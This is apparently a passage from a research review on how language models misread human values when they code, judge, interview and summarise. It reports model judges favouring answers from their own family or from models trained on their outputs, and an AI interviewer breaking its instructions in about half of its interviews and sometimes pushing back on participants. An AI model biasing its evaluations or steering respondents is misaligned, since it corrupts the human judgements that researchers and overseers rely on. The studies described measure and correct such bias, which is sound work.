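The number of values a model mentions by default is a poor guide to the number it can recognise when asked to look for them. The study supports this, since a model-based classifier found a wide range of values in people's comments.

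Russo and colleagues also tested a small version of the loop. They sampled values from the classifier's results for human comments, added them to the models' prompts, and measured the new explanations with the same list of values. The models' ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of mentions. On its own, this would be weak evidence of improvement, because the models may have just repeated the values in their prompts.

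However, the models' verdicts also moved closer to people's. The average gap between how often people and models judged the behaviour acceptable fell from 22 percentage points to 8. This is stronger evidence because Reddit users had labelled their own verdicts, so no model had to interpret them. Prompts based on moral foundations theory did not produce a similar improvement, which suggests that the codes contained useful information about how people judge. The improvement might be smaller on new dilemmas, since the sampled values came from comments on the dilemmas used in the test.

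### Judges that favour related models

Model judges, which compare or score answers, often favour text from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared all four families' answers to 194 prompts. The answers from the judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge assessed its own answers.

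A judge might often choose answers from its own model family because they are better. To separate quality from favouritism, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, counting ties as half, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average. The difference of 7.6 points is the estimate of Qwen's favouritism, and the estimates for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

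A simpler method would have compared each model's support for its own family with its support for the others. This gives misleading gaps of 16 points for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, and about zero for Yi, whose answers were the weakest.

Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human judgements, because quality scores from the same model judges could share those judges' bias. Accounting for these human judgements hardly changed the estimate. The check is imprecise, though, since the two human reviewers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

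Familiar wording may explain much of the favouritism. On average, judges gave each word or word fragment in answers from models in their own family about twice the probability they gave those in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused the effect.

Models vary in how much they favour their own answers. After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two weaker Claude models showed almost no such preference and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them, but relatively little in GPT-4o.

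These studies measure which answers a model prefers rather than how accurately it codes values, so they can't supply the error rates for the numerical example. A judge could favour answers from related models and still code values equally well in all answers. But if models also detect values more easily in familiar wording, their errors would differ between human and model text, which is when the loop does harm. Developers should test for this difference instead of assuming that the errors will cancel out.

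### Interviews and summaries

An AI interviewer can change the results before coding begins. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 US adults to different combinations of AI interviews and standard questions about immigration and tariffs.

People who discussed immigration with the AI before answering a standard question were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. The interview had no such effect on views about tariffs. When the standard question came first, people who then talked to the AI were more likely to change their answer when asked again later. For immigration, they were 13 percentage points more likely to do so than people who had no follow-up. A fixed question asking why they held their view raised that likelihood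 by 6 points.

After an AI interview, opinions tended to become slightly more extreme, by 0.064 points for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs. The fixed question had a similar effect on immigration answers, at 0.057 points, so much of the polarisation may come from having to explain an opinion, whoever or whatever asks. These results do not show that the AI moved people towards its own values.

Interviews also affected which reasons people gave. On average, people gave 0.75 more reasons about immigration in the AI interview than in response to the fixed question, and 0.63 more about tariffs. Supporters of tariffs mentioned domestic production more often if the AI interview came after the fixed question, and protecting jobs more often if it came before. Even with perfect coding, changing the order could change how these reasons rank in a study that counts them.

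A model that reviewed the interviews flagged the AI for breaking its instructions in about half of them, nearly always by asking two questions at once. The reviewing model flagged corrections of the participant in about 6% of interviews and pushback in about 5%, but after a closer look, the researchers thought even these figures might be too high. In many cases flagged as pushback, the AI had asked for examples, elaborated on positions the participant might hold, or given more details about the topic.

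*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI interviewer with human ones, which Austin and colleagues did not do. In written chats, 41 university students told either a person or a small open model about times when they had needed academic help. The AI asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a fairly large one. Only students who talked to the AI skipped questions.

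Human interviewers influence people as well. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), participants sounded more positive and assertive with a human than with an AI, though only 24 of them spoke to a human. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites early evidence that most people are at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human, especially about sensitive topics. People might therefore tell an AI about values they would hide from a human. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated the AI interviewer as impartial, but people may not notice when a question steers them.

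Summaries can introduce a different error. Austin and colleagues asked a model to list the main reasons people gave and to label each one's prevalence as high, medium or low. They then had a model code the individual comments. The summary of why people supported letting undocumented immigrants stay included these reasons:

| Reason | Prevalence according to the summary | Share of comments coded with it |
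|---|---|---|
| Economic contribution | High | 43.7% |
| Family and humanitarian concerns | High | 13.5% |
| No criminal record | Medium | 48.6% |
| Moral and ethical considerations | Medium | 30.3% |

The summary identified sensible reasons but ranked some of them badly. The most common reason was rated only "medium", while one that appeared in fewer than a seventh of the comments was rated "high". A model also assigned the codes used to calculate these shares, but the researchers reviewed samples of 300 labels and found only 4 that were clearly wrong. Developers who want to know what most people care about should therefore count codes instead of relying on a model's summary.

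### How much human input remains

A misreading is more likely to go uncorrected if people take part in fewer stages of the research. In their review, Smart and colleagues argue that the field is moving towards what they call "alignment without humans", in which researchers use models to generate preferences, give feedback and evaluate the results. Some researchers justify this by describing human judgements as unreliable, expensive or slow.

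The review also found that 79% of the 94 papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for them, and 91% don't specify whose values they mean. Only 29 papers state how many human raters took part. It is hard to show that a model misinterpreted people's values when a paper doesn't define the values or describe the people.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each paper, and alpha ranged from −0.02 to 0.43 across questions. It was 0.25 for whether a paper defines values. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the figures for the 15 questions in their table average about 70%.

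The sample may also overstate how dominant preferences are in alignment research as a whole, because Smart and colleagues searched for papers that cite four influential papers, all closely associated with training models on human preferences. The search covered 2016 to 2024, so it can't show how common the practice is now. The review's examples show that the shift towards models has happened, but not how far it has gone.

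Relying on preferences is a different problem from circular interpretation. When a person chooses answer A over answer B, the choice can enter the training data without a model interpreting it. The data may leave out the person's reasons, but they still contain a human judgement. The risk of circularity is greater when one model chooses for an imagined person and another model checks the result.

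### Using another developer's model

Switching to another developer's model can reduce favouritism towards one model family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, for example, using judges from other families to assess Qwen's answers would remove the Qwen judge's extra 7.6 points of support.

A company's name is a poor guide to which models are related, because one company's model may be trained on another's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Mistral and Qwen models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the results. Their leakage score measures how much judges favour versions trained on their own answers. If one judge gives the version trained on its answers a 60% win rate and another judge gives that version 40%, the average is 50%, and the first judge's rate is 20% above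 it. The score averages this figure across the two judges, each judging the version trained on its own answers.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral versions and 27.9% for the Qwen versions. So a judge can favour a model from another company if that model was trained on the judge's answers. Li and colleagues found that the problem was worst for subjective questions, which is a concern for work on values. Since developers often don't disclose their training data, outsiders may be unable to tell which models are related in this way.

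With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the judges, the scores were close to zero. This could mean that neither judge favoured its own version, but two judges with the same preferences would also produce a score near zero, because replacing one with the other would change very little. Correlated coding errors create the same difficulty, because models from two companies can make the same misreading.

The numerical example also shows that switching coders partway through can distort the comparison. This happens if one developer's model finds 60% of cases in people's statements and another's finds 90% in the new model's answers, even if each coder treats human and model text alike. It is better to use the same coder for both kinds of text, then repeat the whole comparison with a coder from another developer. If the results differ, at least one coder has a problem, but human checks are still necessary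 when they agree because the coders may share a mistake.

### Human coders and an outside sample

Human coders bring their own values too. For example, most of the students who coded moral content in tweets leaned liberal and placed little importance on purity. Replacing a model with a few people with similar values could exchange one bias for another.

Separate teams of people often make different mistakes, so later studies may expose them. If hundreds of studies use the same model, its mistakes can recur in all of them, and developers may then use those results to train and evaluate new models.

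On many coding tasks, capable models also agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. This makes it less likely that a model's interpretations are very different from human ones. But most of those tests used text written by people, so they can't rule out that the model finds values more easily in text written by models than in text written by people, which would make a comparison of the two misleading.

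Having people code a sample can reveal this difference. In the example where the coder reports 27% for both groups, people could code 500 human statements and 500 model answers without seeing the coder's labels. If their coding were accurate, they would find the value in about 40% of the statements and 26% of the answers. The margin of error on this 14-point gap would be about 6 points, so the sample would clearly show that the coder's match was false. Researchers could then use the human codes to correct both figures.

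The coders should not know which texts came from a model, though they will sometimes be able to tell from the style. They should come from different backgrounds, because people, too, may recognise a value more easily when the text names it. Where possible, researchers should ask the people who wrote the statements what they meant, since coders of any background might miss the point of the remark about the grandmother.

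Checking a sample of codes can't correct problems introduced earlier, when a model interviews participants or writes the codebook. To find missing categories, people need to read some of the original statements without the model's codebook. To measure a model interviewer's influence, researchers need to randomly assign some participants to a human interviewer or a fixed set of questions instead.
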